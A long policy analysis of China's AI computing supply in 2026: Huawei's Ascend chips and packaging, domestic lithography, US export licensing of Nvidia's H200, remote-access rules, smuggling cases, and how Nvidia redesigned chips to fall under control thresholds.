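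Launching the 960DT early helps customers who want a faster chip, but it may add little to total computing power. The 960 does twice as much arithmetic as the 950DT and has twice as much memory. With a fixed supply of memory, Huawei could make only half as many 960s as 950DTs, which would do the same total arithmetic, though with more bandwidth. Only the 970 does more arithmetic per gigabyte.

A chip that is four times as fast doesn't necessarily get four times as much computing from a wafer. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, which the 970 will probably use, to fit only 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Without a better architecture, Huawei would need about 3.3 times as much silicon per chip to reach the promised fourfold gain. Faster design could reduce that amount by helping Huawei improve the architecture.

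The 950PR is the best example so far of design getting around a memory shortage. Epoch AI thinks it uses memory similar to LPDDR, the kind found in phones, which CXMT can make in large amounts. Huawei built the chip for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. The chip can process many tokens together, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches and slow memory matters less. Huawei can save its HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answers. This design lets Huawei make 750,000 more chips in 2026, though they are much less useful for other work.

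### Linking hundreds of weaker chips

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 GPUs in a single rack. McGuire cites an estimate by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, which would make a CloudMatrix equal to about 230 H100s. By peak 8-bit speed, an NVL72 with B300s equals about 165 H100s. Huawei's system would be about 1.4 times as powerful, using more than five times as many chips.

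It also uses about four times as much power as an NVL72 with Nvidia's earlier GB200 chips, according to analysts' estimates from 2025, so each calculation takes at least twice as much energy. China may be able to supply that power, since McGuire counts electricity generation among the areas in which China equals or surpasses the United States.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will link 8,192 chips and do 8 quintillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Converge Digest. That is about as much as 25 of Nvidia's B300 racks, but the chips will not always work together as well. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, all 72 GPUs can send data to one another at full speed at once. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so it uses a hierarchy, which Epoch AI describes as 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Chips in different groups share connections,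 which can become congested.

Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement. Each is divided into many specialised parts and sends each token to only a few of them. Spreading the parts over many chips gives the model more memory, and the messages between the chips are small. Training is harder. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. In September 2026 leading Chinese companies still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips and used domestic chips more for running them, according to The Straits Times.

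Customers are nevertheless buying the systems. Huawei says it has shipped more than 1,000 of its smaller linked systems to over 370 customers, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, but it has not said how many chips they contain. Linking chips makes large jobs possible but does not increase the number of chips, and all of Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would fill fewer than 4,000 CloudMatrix systems.

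China's output could still be enough for one company to compete. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory to match an American one. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. This would be a large cluster, equal on paper to about 80,000 H100s. It would use up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. CSIS expects concentrating chips this way to fail in the long run if training one frontier model comes to require millions of them.

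### Stacking logic and memory

Since SMIC cannot print much smaller transistors, Huawei plans to stack one layer of logic on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Engineers split a circuit between two dies and join the dies face to face through tiny copper pads. A signal can then take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the die, which saves time and energy. The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a chip in a phone series that Huawei presented on 1 October 2026, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Huawei reports 54 percent more transistors per unit of area, 41 percent less power and a 13 percent higher clock speed.

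The density figure counts the transistors in both layers but only the area of one. A folded chip needs two dies, so folding does not put more transistors on each wafer. It also makes yield a bigger problem. If 70 percent of small phone dies work, 49 percent of randomly matched pairs will have two good dies. At the same defect density, 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and only about 1 percent of pairs would have two good dies. Manufacturers can avoid some of this loss by testing the dies before joining them, but they still have to power and cool two layers of a hot AI chip.

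Huawei could also stack memory on top of the logic. In an ordinary AI chip, data from the HBM enters through the edges of the logic die. If engineers double the die's length and width, its area and arithmetic capacity grow fourfold, but its edges only double in length. Memory stacked on the logic can connect across the whole surface, so bandwidth can grow as fast as arithmetic capacity. This might one day let Huawei replace HBM with cheaper memory, although a chip would still need the same number of gigabytes.

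These ideas will come too late to affect the present shortage. Epoch AI expects the first folded Ascend in 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack logic made on a far denser process in 2028. But China's packaging companies are experienced, and US rules don't cover most of the tools for joining dies.

### AI-designed processors in China

Chinese researchers are also trying to automate chip design. The best-known project is QiMeng, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2023 researchers there reported that their program had generated a 32-bit processor in five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The manufactured chip could run the Linux operating system, but it was only about as fast as an Intel 486 from around 1990. A later QiMeng processor is comparable to the Cortex-A53, a small Arm design from 2012.

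Unlike VerCore, the first of these processors has been manufactured. But these processors are far too simple to be evidence that AI can make up for the difference between SMIC and TSMC.

AI may help Huawei sooner by writing kernels than by designing chips, because Huawei's programming tools are years behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI cites a test in which changing the inference software raised the output of an Nvidia GB300 system from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per GPU. American companies can also use AI to improve their software, but theirs is already better, so they may have less to gain.

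### Home-grown lithography

SMIC still depends on ASML's immersion machines, and Dutch rules already restrict some of them. In July 2026 Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun mass production of a Chinese immersion machine. The company plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to deliver the first ones to SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. ASML makes 130 machines a year, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

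Reuters' source said the Chinese machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. The Insider's expert was more sceptical. SMEE, one of the companies whose engineers joined Aishengna, had been promising a 28-nanometre machine for about ten years, but the most advanced one it had mass-produced was a 90-nanometre model.

A month before the news, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not make immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* presents the forecast as already refuted, which is premature because five untested machines are not commercial-scale production. If SMIC used 20 such machines on its regular production lines in 2027 or 2028, the forecast would look much too pessimistic.

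EUV is much further away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine that was still years from production, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date.

The newest hardware is a light source from the startup Langdao Silex, which claims an output of 15 watts. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. Exposing the light-sensitive coating on a wafer takes a certain amount of energy, so it would take about 17 times as long at 15 watts. The real difference is probably larger because, as Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* explains, Langdao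 seems to measure the light where it is produced, while ASML measures it after the collecting mirror. A complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and moving stages.

Langdao promises a commercial product in three to five years. Experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are useless.

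### Have the controls helped or hurt Chinese industry?

In *The Limits of Chip Export Controls*, CSIS argues that the controls have pushed China into building an industry that may eventually overtake its rivals. Huawei seemed in permanent decline after the United States cut it off from American technology in 2019, but by 2024 it was selling phones with advanced chips made by SMIC. One series of phones contained 33 Chinese components and only 5 foreign ones. CXMT and other Chinese memory makers went from almost nothing to 5 percent of the world market in five years. Because of the controls, Chinese suppliers also gain customers who would otherwise have bought better foreign products.

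It is hard to know how much of this progress the controls caused. Beijing included semiconductors in its Made in China 2025 plan, which it announced in 2015, well before the main restrictions. ASML's finance chief has warned that a proposed US law, the MATCH Act, would push China to build its own tools, but ASML would lose sales under tighter rules.

McGuire thinks the controls are working. He calculates that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's around the end of 2025, when he wrote, and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by then would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's total computing power. But Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, writes that "the effective gap is narrowing" because of better packaging, networks and software.

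For 2026 and 2027, the evidence favours McGuire. Chan's improvements are real, but they would have to multiply the useful output of Huawei's chips many times to offset a difference of about 25 to 1 in total computing power. China's chip output can grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia's if Nvidia's grows faster.

The years after 2028 are less certain. CXMT's HBM capacity may grow 20-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. Nvidia's plans can also slip, and its denser Rubin Ultra racks have reportedly been pushed back to 2028. But Epoch AI calculates that even under very optimistic assumptions about growth in Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

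| Development | Expected | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled foreign HBM runs out | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| About 20 Chinese immersion machines in one year | 2027 | The Information, cited by The Straits Times |
| Chip performance holds Huawei back about as much as HBM | 2028 | Epoch AI |
| Commercial Chinese EUV light source | 2029–2031 | Langdao Silex, cited by Jo |
| First Ascend chip with LogicFolding | 2030 | Epoch AI |
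| Stacked chips as dense as a 1.4-nanometre process | 2031 | Huawei, cited by *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* |
| Chinese immersion machines on a commercial scale | Mid-2030s | AI Futures Project, cited by *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* |
| Viable Chinese EUV machine | Not before the mid-2030s | Experts cited by Jo |

Even by optimistic estimates, EUV and stacked Ascend chips will not arrive until around 2030. A chip that AI helps Huawei design in 2026 or 2027 will therefore have to be made with the type of machine SMIC uses now and whatever memory Huawei can get.

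## What does export licensing stop, and for how long?

Chinese companies would depend much less on SMIC and on Chinese memory if they could import American AI chips. A licence system can delay, cap or block those imports, and these effects differ greatly in size.

Suppose a company orders 100,000 chips and plans to run them for the next five years, which would give it 500,000 chip-years of computing. If the licence comes six months late, the company loses 50,000 chip-years over that period. If the licence covers only 75,000 chips, it loses 125,000. If the licence is refused, it loses all 500,000, unless it can smuggle the chips, rent them abroad or use Chinese ones instead. Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 have faced delays, caps and refusals, and their own government has also restricted imports.

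### The H200, from approval to halt

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in 2022, and until January 2026 BIS reviewed license applications for chips as powerful as the H200 with a presumption of denial. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. Dhar explains in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that Trump required Nvidia to send the chips, which are assembled in Taiwan, through the United States so that officials could collect the money as a tariff and carry out a security check.

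BIS published the rule for these sales on 15 January 2026. It protects US orders, requires tests in a US laboratory and obliges Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, according to Financial Express (2026). It also limits shipments to China and Macau to 50 percent of the quantity shipped to US customers. If BIS counts only American purchases of the same chip, that cap will shrink as American companies move to newer models. If they bought 400,000 H200s one year and 40,000 the next, the limit would fall from 200,000 to 20,000.

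In 2023, BIS took 38 days on average to process a licence application. Business Today reports that a backlog built up after Trump's decision in late 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, but Nvidia says the process still took more than half a year, about five times the 2023 average. For a new chip that needed such a licence, a review that long would use up most of the nine months that OpenAI's team seems to have saved on Jalapeño's design.

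By May BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any chips (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, 2026). In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). For the three months to 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of revenue in China from licensed chips of the H200's generation. That was about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue, up from below 1 percent in the previous quarter, when China first allowed sales.

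On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before, and Congress was pressing the company hard. Nvidia also had little to lose, because other customers had ordered far more than it could supply.

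The sales started about seven months after Trump's announcement and ended about four months later, but they could start again. US export licences are generally good for four years, according to a 2021 Reuters article republished by Up News Info as *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. If the H200 licences follow that pattern, many will last until 2030, when the chip will be badly out of date.

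### Beijing's restrictions

Chinese buyers needed Beijing's approval as well as Washington's. Soon after Trump's announcement, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what they would use them for, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The officials considered allowing imports only for companies that also bought Chinese AI chips, such as Huawei's.

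In the end Beijing approved few purchases. Dhar attributes this to Beijing's wish to promote Chinese technology and its suspicion of the arrangement, under which every chip passed through an American security check. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

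A Chinese company's imports therefore depend on the strictest of several limits:

chips imported = min(chips ordered, US licences, Chinese import permits, chips Nvidia will supply)

US licences were the lowest of these numbers until early 2026. From about May to November, Chinese permits were lower, and since 17 November the number Nvidia will supply has been zero. This makes the H200 a poor test of how much US licensing alone can stop. US approval of all the applications by May would probably have made little difference to deliveries that year, because Beijing was already blocking many of the chips that Washington had allowed.

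Beijing's refusals also suggest that it does not consider its shortage of computing power desperate, or that it is willing to accept the shortage to help its own chipmakers. Chinese companies seem to have wanted many more chips.

### What the committee's records show

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's normally confidential licensing data for Nvidia and AMD. As of 11 May 2026, exporters had asked to sell 3,444,160 AI chips to China and BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26 percent, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X.

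EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest approvals. The table below groups them by parent company.

| Buyer | From Nvidia | From AMD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, owner of TikTok | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
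| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |
| Other buyers (remainder) | Not listed | Not listed | 307,868 |

Seven entries are for 75,000 chips, and none is higher, so BIS seems to have capped each buyer at 75,000 chips from each supplier. Business Today reports that Alibaba had sought about 950,000 chips, so the cap blocked more than nine tenths of its order. BYD asked for 4,000 and received permission for all of them. Such a cap most restricts the companies with the largest plans, which are also the most likely to train frontier models.

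The committee's announcement does not break down the other 2.56 million chips by whether their applications were refused, pending or withdrawn. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that a BIS spokesperson said Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals, which implies that BIS refused at least some of the applications. Alibaba's order accounts for about a third of the 2.56 million chips.

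The total of 3.44 million may also count some demand twice. Business Today reports that Tencent's request was granted in full, but J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report, describes a December 2025 application to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s. If both are right, Nvidia probably replaced that application with a smaller one. The total could then include both applications, which would make the real share approved higher than 26 percent.

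McGuire and Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, drew opposite conclusions from the records. McGuire called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD do account for 31 percent of the approved chips, but only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales, according to Business Today, and the other three returned to it in June. Rasgon thought that approving one chip in four did not look careless.

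Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output for 2026 is equivalent, in arithmetic speed, to 879,868 chips of this class. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have roughly doubled that supply.

### How many chips arrived?

Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. The records mark the licences as "Approved, not shipped", but those records date from May, before the first sales. The Commerce Department had already said in 2021 that exporters use only about half of all licences.

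Nvidia's revenue allows a rough estimate for the months after May. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 chips. Sales in the previous quarter were at most about $1 billion, or another 33,000 chips. The total is therefore at most about 110,000, an eighth of the number approved, and probably lower because the revenue includes other products. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, which fits a total in the tens of thousands. Neither figure includes AMD's chips.

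Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China. This number is hard to reconcile with the others. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, about five times what Nvidia earned from all its licensed sales in the two quarters. The number is also higher than the 580,000 chips, at most, that BIS had approved for Nvidia by May, since AMD's licences covered at least 300,000 of the total. BIS may have approved more later, and Nvidia or its partners may have moved chips to Hong Kong before selling them, but the reported figure may also be too high.

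If 600,000 finished H200s really are in storage, licensing has reduced the world's computing power, not just China's. A refused chip normally goes to another buyer, but nobody is using the chips in storage, and making them used up scarce HBM and packaging capacity.

### How a stalled licence changes production

CNAS reported that H200 sales stalled and Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to newer chips for American customers. As a result, Chinese buyers lost their place in the queue.

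A short licensing delay can therefore lead to a long delay in deliveries. If Nvidia decided to make more H200s for China, it would first have to obtain wafers, memory and packaging that other customers also want. Production could then take up to 26 weeks. Even if BIS and Beijing gave permission immediately, new chips might not arrive for more than half a year, unless Nvidia could use the stock in Hong Kong.

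The January rule's condition on US orders also ties licensing to manufacturing capacity. The H200 uses an older TSMC process than Nvidia's Rubin, so the two chips do not compete directly for wafers, but both need HBM and advanced packaging. When memory makers have sold out, almost every AI chip that goes to China contains HBM that an American buyer could have used. BIS approved nearly 880,000 chips anyway, so it cannot have applied the condition strictly enough to count that HBM. If it did so in future, the memory shortage alone would stop most sales.

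Buyers in friendlier countries can face delays too. In November 2025 the United States approved exports of tens of thousands of AI chips, worth an estimated $1 billion, to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*. A Gulf company whose licence is delayed can still receive all the chips it ordered once the licence is granted. But while chips are in short supply, a supplier may give the company's place in the production queue to a customer that needs no licence.

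### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one abroad. Chinese companies have trained AI models in data centres in Thailand and Malaysia, as Goel (2026) explains in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. The chips never enter China, and before November 2026 BIS did not treat the rental as an export.

Chips in data centres abroad have probably given Chinese companies much more computing power than the H200 licences did. Customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October, according to Inquisitr. That comes to about $11 billion, of which licensed chips for China account for $2.4 billion. The other $8.6 billion may include gaming hardware as well as AI chips for data centres abroad, so it does not measure rentals directly. It also leaves out chips that foreign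 companies bought and rented to Chinese customers.

BIS tried to close this route with a new rule in November. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give companies from China or certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such access is highly probable. The limit applies to the total in one data centre or several linked ones. The rule also covers data centres that train models for Chinese companies, so a customer cannot avoid it by ordering the finished model instead of renting the chips.

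It takes about 750 H100s to reach this threshold, but only about 214 B300s, which would fill three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. As chips become faster, fewer will fit under the limit. A cluster of 750 H100s can run a finished model for many customers, but it is far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. For comparison, DeepSeek is planning a cluster of 160,000 Ascend chips. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected providers for inference, while losing access to the large clusters it needs for training.

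Companies that already provide remote access above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date to continue. Counted from mid-November, when BIS issued the rule, this period would end in mid-February 2027. Suppliers must also ask foreign data centres whether they have Chinese customers. If a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must normally assume that it needs a licence.

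The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The requirement applies even if the data centre receiving the chips has no Chinese customers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report to BIS every month. At the same time, BIS formally removed the worldwide licensing system and country quotas of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had said in May 2025 it would rescind.

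Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, The Vanguard USA reports. That is about five or six times what Nvidia would earn in a year from licensed sales to China at the October quarter's rate. Some of that loss may come from the new licences for the five countries, but the forecast suggests that BIS has closed a much larger route than the one it opened in January.

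Kress disagreed with Jefferies and expected no effect on revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If she is right, the rule will move computing power from Chinese users to others without reducing the total. Chinese users could keep that computing power if data centres hide who their customers are, or if BIS grants many licences. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised countermeasures but has not specified them.

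### Smuggling

Licensing cannot limit chips that nobody declares, and smugglers can supply Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow anyone to export to China. In April 2026, after a classified briefing, the chairmen of two House committees named smuggling and remote access among China's main ways around the controls (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026).

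The best-documented smuggling case is fairly small. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, equal to 0.6 percent of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

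In a second, possibly much larger case, US authorities are investigating whether a company called Megaspeed smuggled chips into China. Dhar writes that Aivres, a subsidiary of a Chinese company under US sanctions, exported billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips to Megaspeed. Each billion dollars would buy about 33,000 chips at the same assumed price. But nobody has shown in court how many of Megaspeed's chips, if any, ended up in China, and the company could have kept them in data centres elsewhere.

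These two cases are not enough to estimate total smuggling. Prosecutors find only some smugglers, so the $160 million is a lower limit on attempted smuggling, whether or not it succeeded. To provide as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output, smugglers would have to bring in about $26 billion worth of H100s in a year. That would be hard to hide, but a fraction of it could supply one leading AI laboratory.

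The licence applications contained warning signs. Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, as companies that might install the chips. New York Times reporters who visited the firms' offices in China found them empty, and nobody there had heard of either firm. In April 2026 Nvidia applied to sell more than 40,000 H200s to a company with ties to Megaspeed, though Nvidia says it never shipped any. Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as low in every application. Few licensed chips reached China, so little smuggling can have happened through these sales, but the applications suggest that BIS would have had trouble checking where 880,000 chips went.

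Enforcement also slowed. Gregory Meeks, the leading Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to an export control list since October (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). This was the longest gap in more than a decade, and a smuggler can register a new company in far less time.

Technical evidence may eventually help. The Indian Express describes a study of Chinese developers' open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers found numerical patterns in the parameters that suggest the models were trained on Blackwell chips, which supports earlier claims by US officials about DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But the patterns can identify only the type of chip, not the country it was in. A model trained on Blackwells rented in Malaysia would show the same patterns as one trained on Blackwells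 smuggled into China.

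## Can faster redesign get round the rules?

A company that cannot get a licence can try to sell a chip that does not need one. US rules define controlled chips by measurable limits. Nvidia has repeatedly altered its products for China to fall just below those limits, and each time officials eventually moved them.

| Chip | Limits when Nvidia designed it | What Nvidia changed | From rule to product | From product to new rule |
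|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022: TPP of 4,800 together with links of 600 GB/s | Cut the A100's links from 600 to 400 GB/s | 1 month (November 2022) | 11 months (October 2023) |
| H800 | The same | Cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 GB/s, and most of its 64-bit arithmetic | 5 months (March 2023) | 7 months (October 2023) |
| H20 | October 2023: TPP and performance density | Cut TPP from about 15,800 to about 2,370 | About 4 months (first orders, February 2024) | About 14 months (letter of April 2025) |

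Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits on both computing performance and the speed of its data links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and left the arithmetic that AI models use untouched. These models make little use of 64-bit numbers, which matter mainly for scientific simulation.

Slow links make it harder to train one model on many chips, but programmers can compensate for part of the loss. DeepSeek reportedly trained a model on a few thousand H800s after adapting its software to their slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training as the controlled ones. Its new rule stopped further sales, but Chinese companies kept the chips they had already bought.

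The one-month figure for the A800 slightly overstates how quickly Nvidia responded. The US government had told the company by letter in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 would need licences, so Nvidia had more than two months to prepare, which is still far less time than it takes to design and manufacture a new chip.

### Disabled features and new dies

Nvidia could move so fast because it reused existing dies for the A800 and H800. A manufacturer can permanently switch off parts of a finished die, for example by blowing tiny fuses, and Nvidia already did this to sell chips with defective cores. For the A800 and H800, it only had to switch off some links, adjust the software and test the result.

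The H20 was a bigger change because Nvidia gave it a different combination of cores and memory, and had to package and test it as a separate product. But it appears to use the same die as the H100, with nearly half the cores switched off and the rest slowed down. If so, none of the three chips needed a new tape-out.

AI-assisted design would therefore have saved Nvidia very little time, because there was no nine-month design project to shorten. It could have helped engineers choose the best configuration under the limits or rewrite kernels for it.

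Faster design would matter more if Nvidia couldn't make a useful product that complied with a rule by disabling parts of an existing chip. Suppose it had needed a new die each time, with nine months for design and a year for manufacturing and preparation, so that the chip arrived 21 months after the rule. The 2022 limits lasted 12 months and the 2023 limits lasted about 18 before officials stopped the H20, so the new chip would have missed both periods. If AI had cut design to three months, the chip would have arrived in month 15, too late for the first period but with about three months of sales in the second. Even if design had taken no time, the chip would have had only about six months of sales in the second period.

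A fast team could prepare several chip variants before officials publish a rule. But each variant would need its own masks and production run, and the team would have to guess what the rule will measure.

### Measures that are harder to design around

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a criterion and replaced it with performance density, according to Mondaq:

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

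This test is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips. The table converts the combined limits for data-centre chips into die sizes to make them easier to follow. A chip needs no licence or advance notice if its density is below the figure in the second column.

| TPP | Density must be below | Smallest die that qualifies at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | No limit | – |
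| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 | 750 mm² |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 | 3,000 mm² |
| 4,800 or more | Always controlled | – |

Shrinking the circuits does not help under this test, because the same performance on a smaller die has a higher density. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 on a die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, just inside the second row. The third row is nearly useless to a designer, because 3,000 square millimetres is almost four times the area of the largest die that current machines can print.

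The rule thus forces a seller to waste silicon. Each H20 takes up as much of a wafer as an H100 but does about 15 percent as much arithmetic. When wafers are scarce, selling an H20 to China means giving up more than six times as much computing power that could have been sold elsewhere.

The rules still leave a gap at the bottom of the table. Nvidia's L2, another chip for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 1,550, so the density test does not apply to it. It would take about ten L2s to match the arithmetic of one H100. Each would need its own memory, and the L2 has no fast links between chips, which makes it a poor choice for training. BIS also kept a middle zone for chips just below the main limits. Exporters must notify BIS before selling these chips, so officials learn of some of these designs before Nvidia ships them.

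Neither test measured memory, and Nvidia took advantage of this. The H20 can read 4.0 terabytes per second from its HBM, compared with 3.35 for the H100. If a model's parameters take up 50 gigabytes, the H20 can read all of them 80 times per second and the H100 67 times. For a single user, the H20 could therefore generate text about a fifth faster than the H100, even though it was meant to be the weaker chip. It is much slower than the H100 at training and at serving many users at once.

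BIS began to restrict memory in December 2024, when it controlled HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of stack area. Del Sozzo and colleagues reckon that this generally restricts everything newer than HBM2, a standard about eight years old. But the limit does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, so it hurt Chinese companies that make their own AI chips while Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

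The January 2026 rule for chips like the H200 caps TPP at 21,000 and memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), less than half a percent below the cap. AMD had launched the chip more than a year before the rule, so in this case officials probably set the limit to fit the chip.

### Letters that take effect at once

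BIS can restrict a product without writing a new rule, by telling a company in an "is-informed" letter that the product now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment.

Nvidia received such a letter about the H20 on 9 April 2025. It covered the H20 and any other chip with the same memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or combination of the two, so it would also have covered a slightly altered H20. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell and parts it had promised to buy. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August it asked for 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

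For a company deciding whether to design around a rule, that write-off probably matters more than the months of lost sales. A chip made to fit one country's rules has few other buyers, and officials can wait to restrict it until the company has paid for the wafers. Faster design doesn't reduce this risk, because most of the money is in the inventory.

BIS has since gone further by applying its reading of a 2023 rule retroactively. The rule covers chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. In November 2026 BIS stated that this phrase had always covered some chips in foreign data centres whose main users were Chinese companies. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that BIS wants companies that read the phrase more narrowly to report themselves. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), from another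 law firm, Morrison Foerster, calls such claims by BIS contestable. If courts accept them, a company that follows the wording of a rule will not know whether it is safe.

These powers let officials respond in days, but only if they want to. They knew about the H20 for more than a year before stopping it, then reversed the decision three months later. The delay came from politics and priorities at least as much as from the time it takes to write a rule.

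### Cutting off design software

Another approach is to control the software designers need to work quickly. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, dominate EDA software, and the AI agents that now design chips mostly operate these tools rather than replace them. Since August 2022 the United States has required licences to export software specially designed for gate-all-around transistors, the type used in TSMC's 2-nanometre process.

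In late May 2025 BIS went much further, telling the three companies by letter that they needed licences to supply their EDA software to customers in China, including ordinary software that had been freely available. It withdrew the requirement on 2 July, after the United States and China reached an agreement that also eased Chinese exports of rare-earth metals. The restriction lasted about six weeks, a small part of even a nine-month design project.

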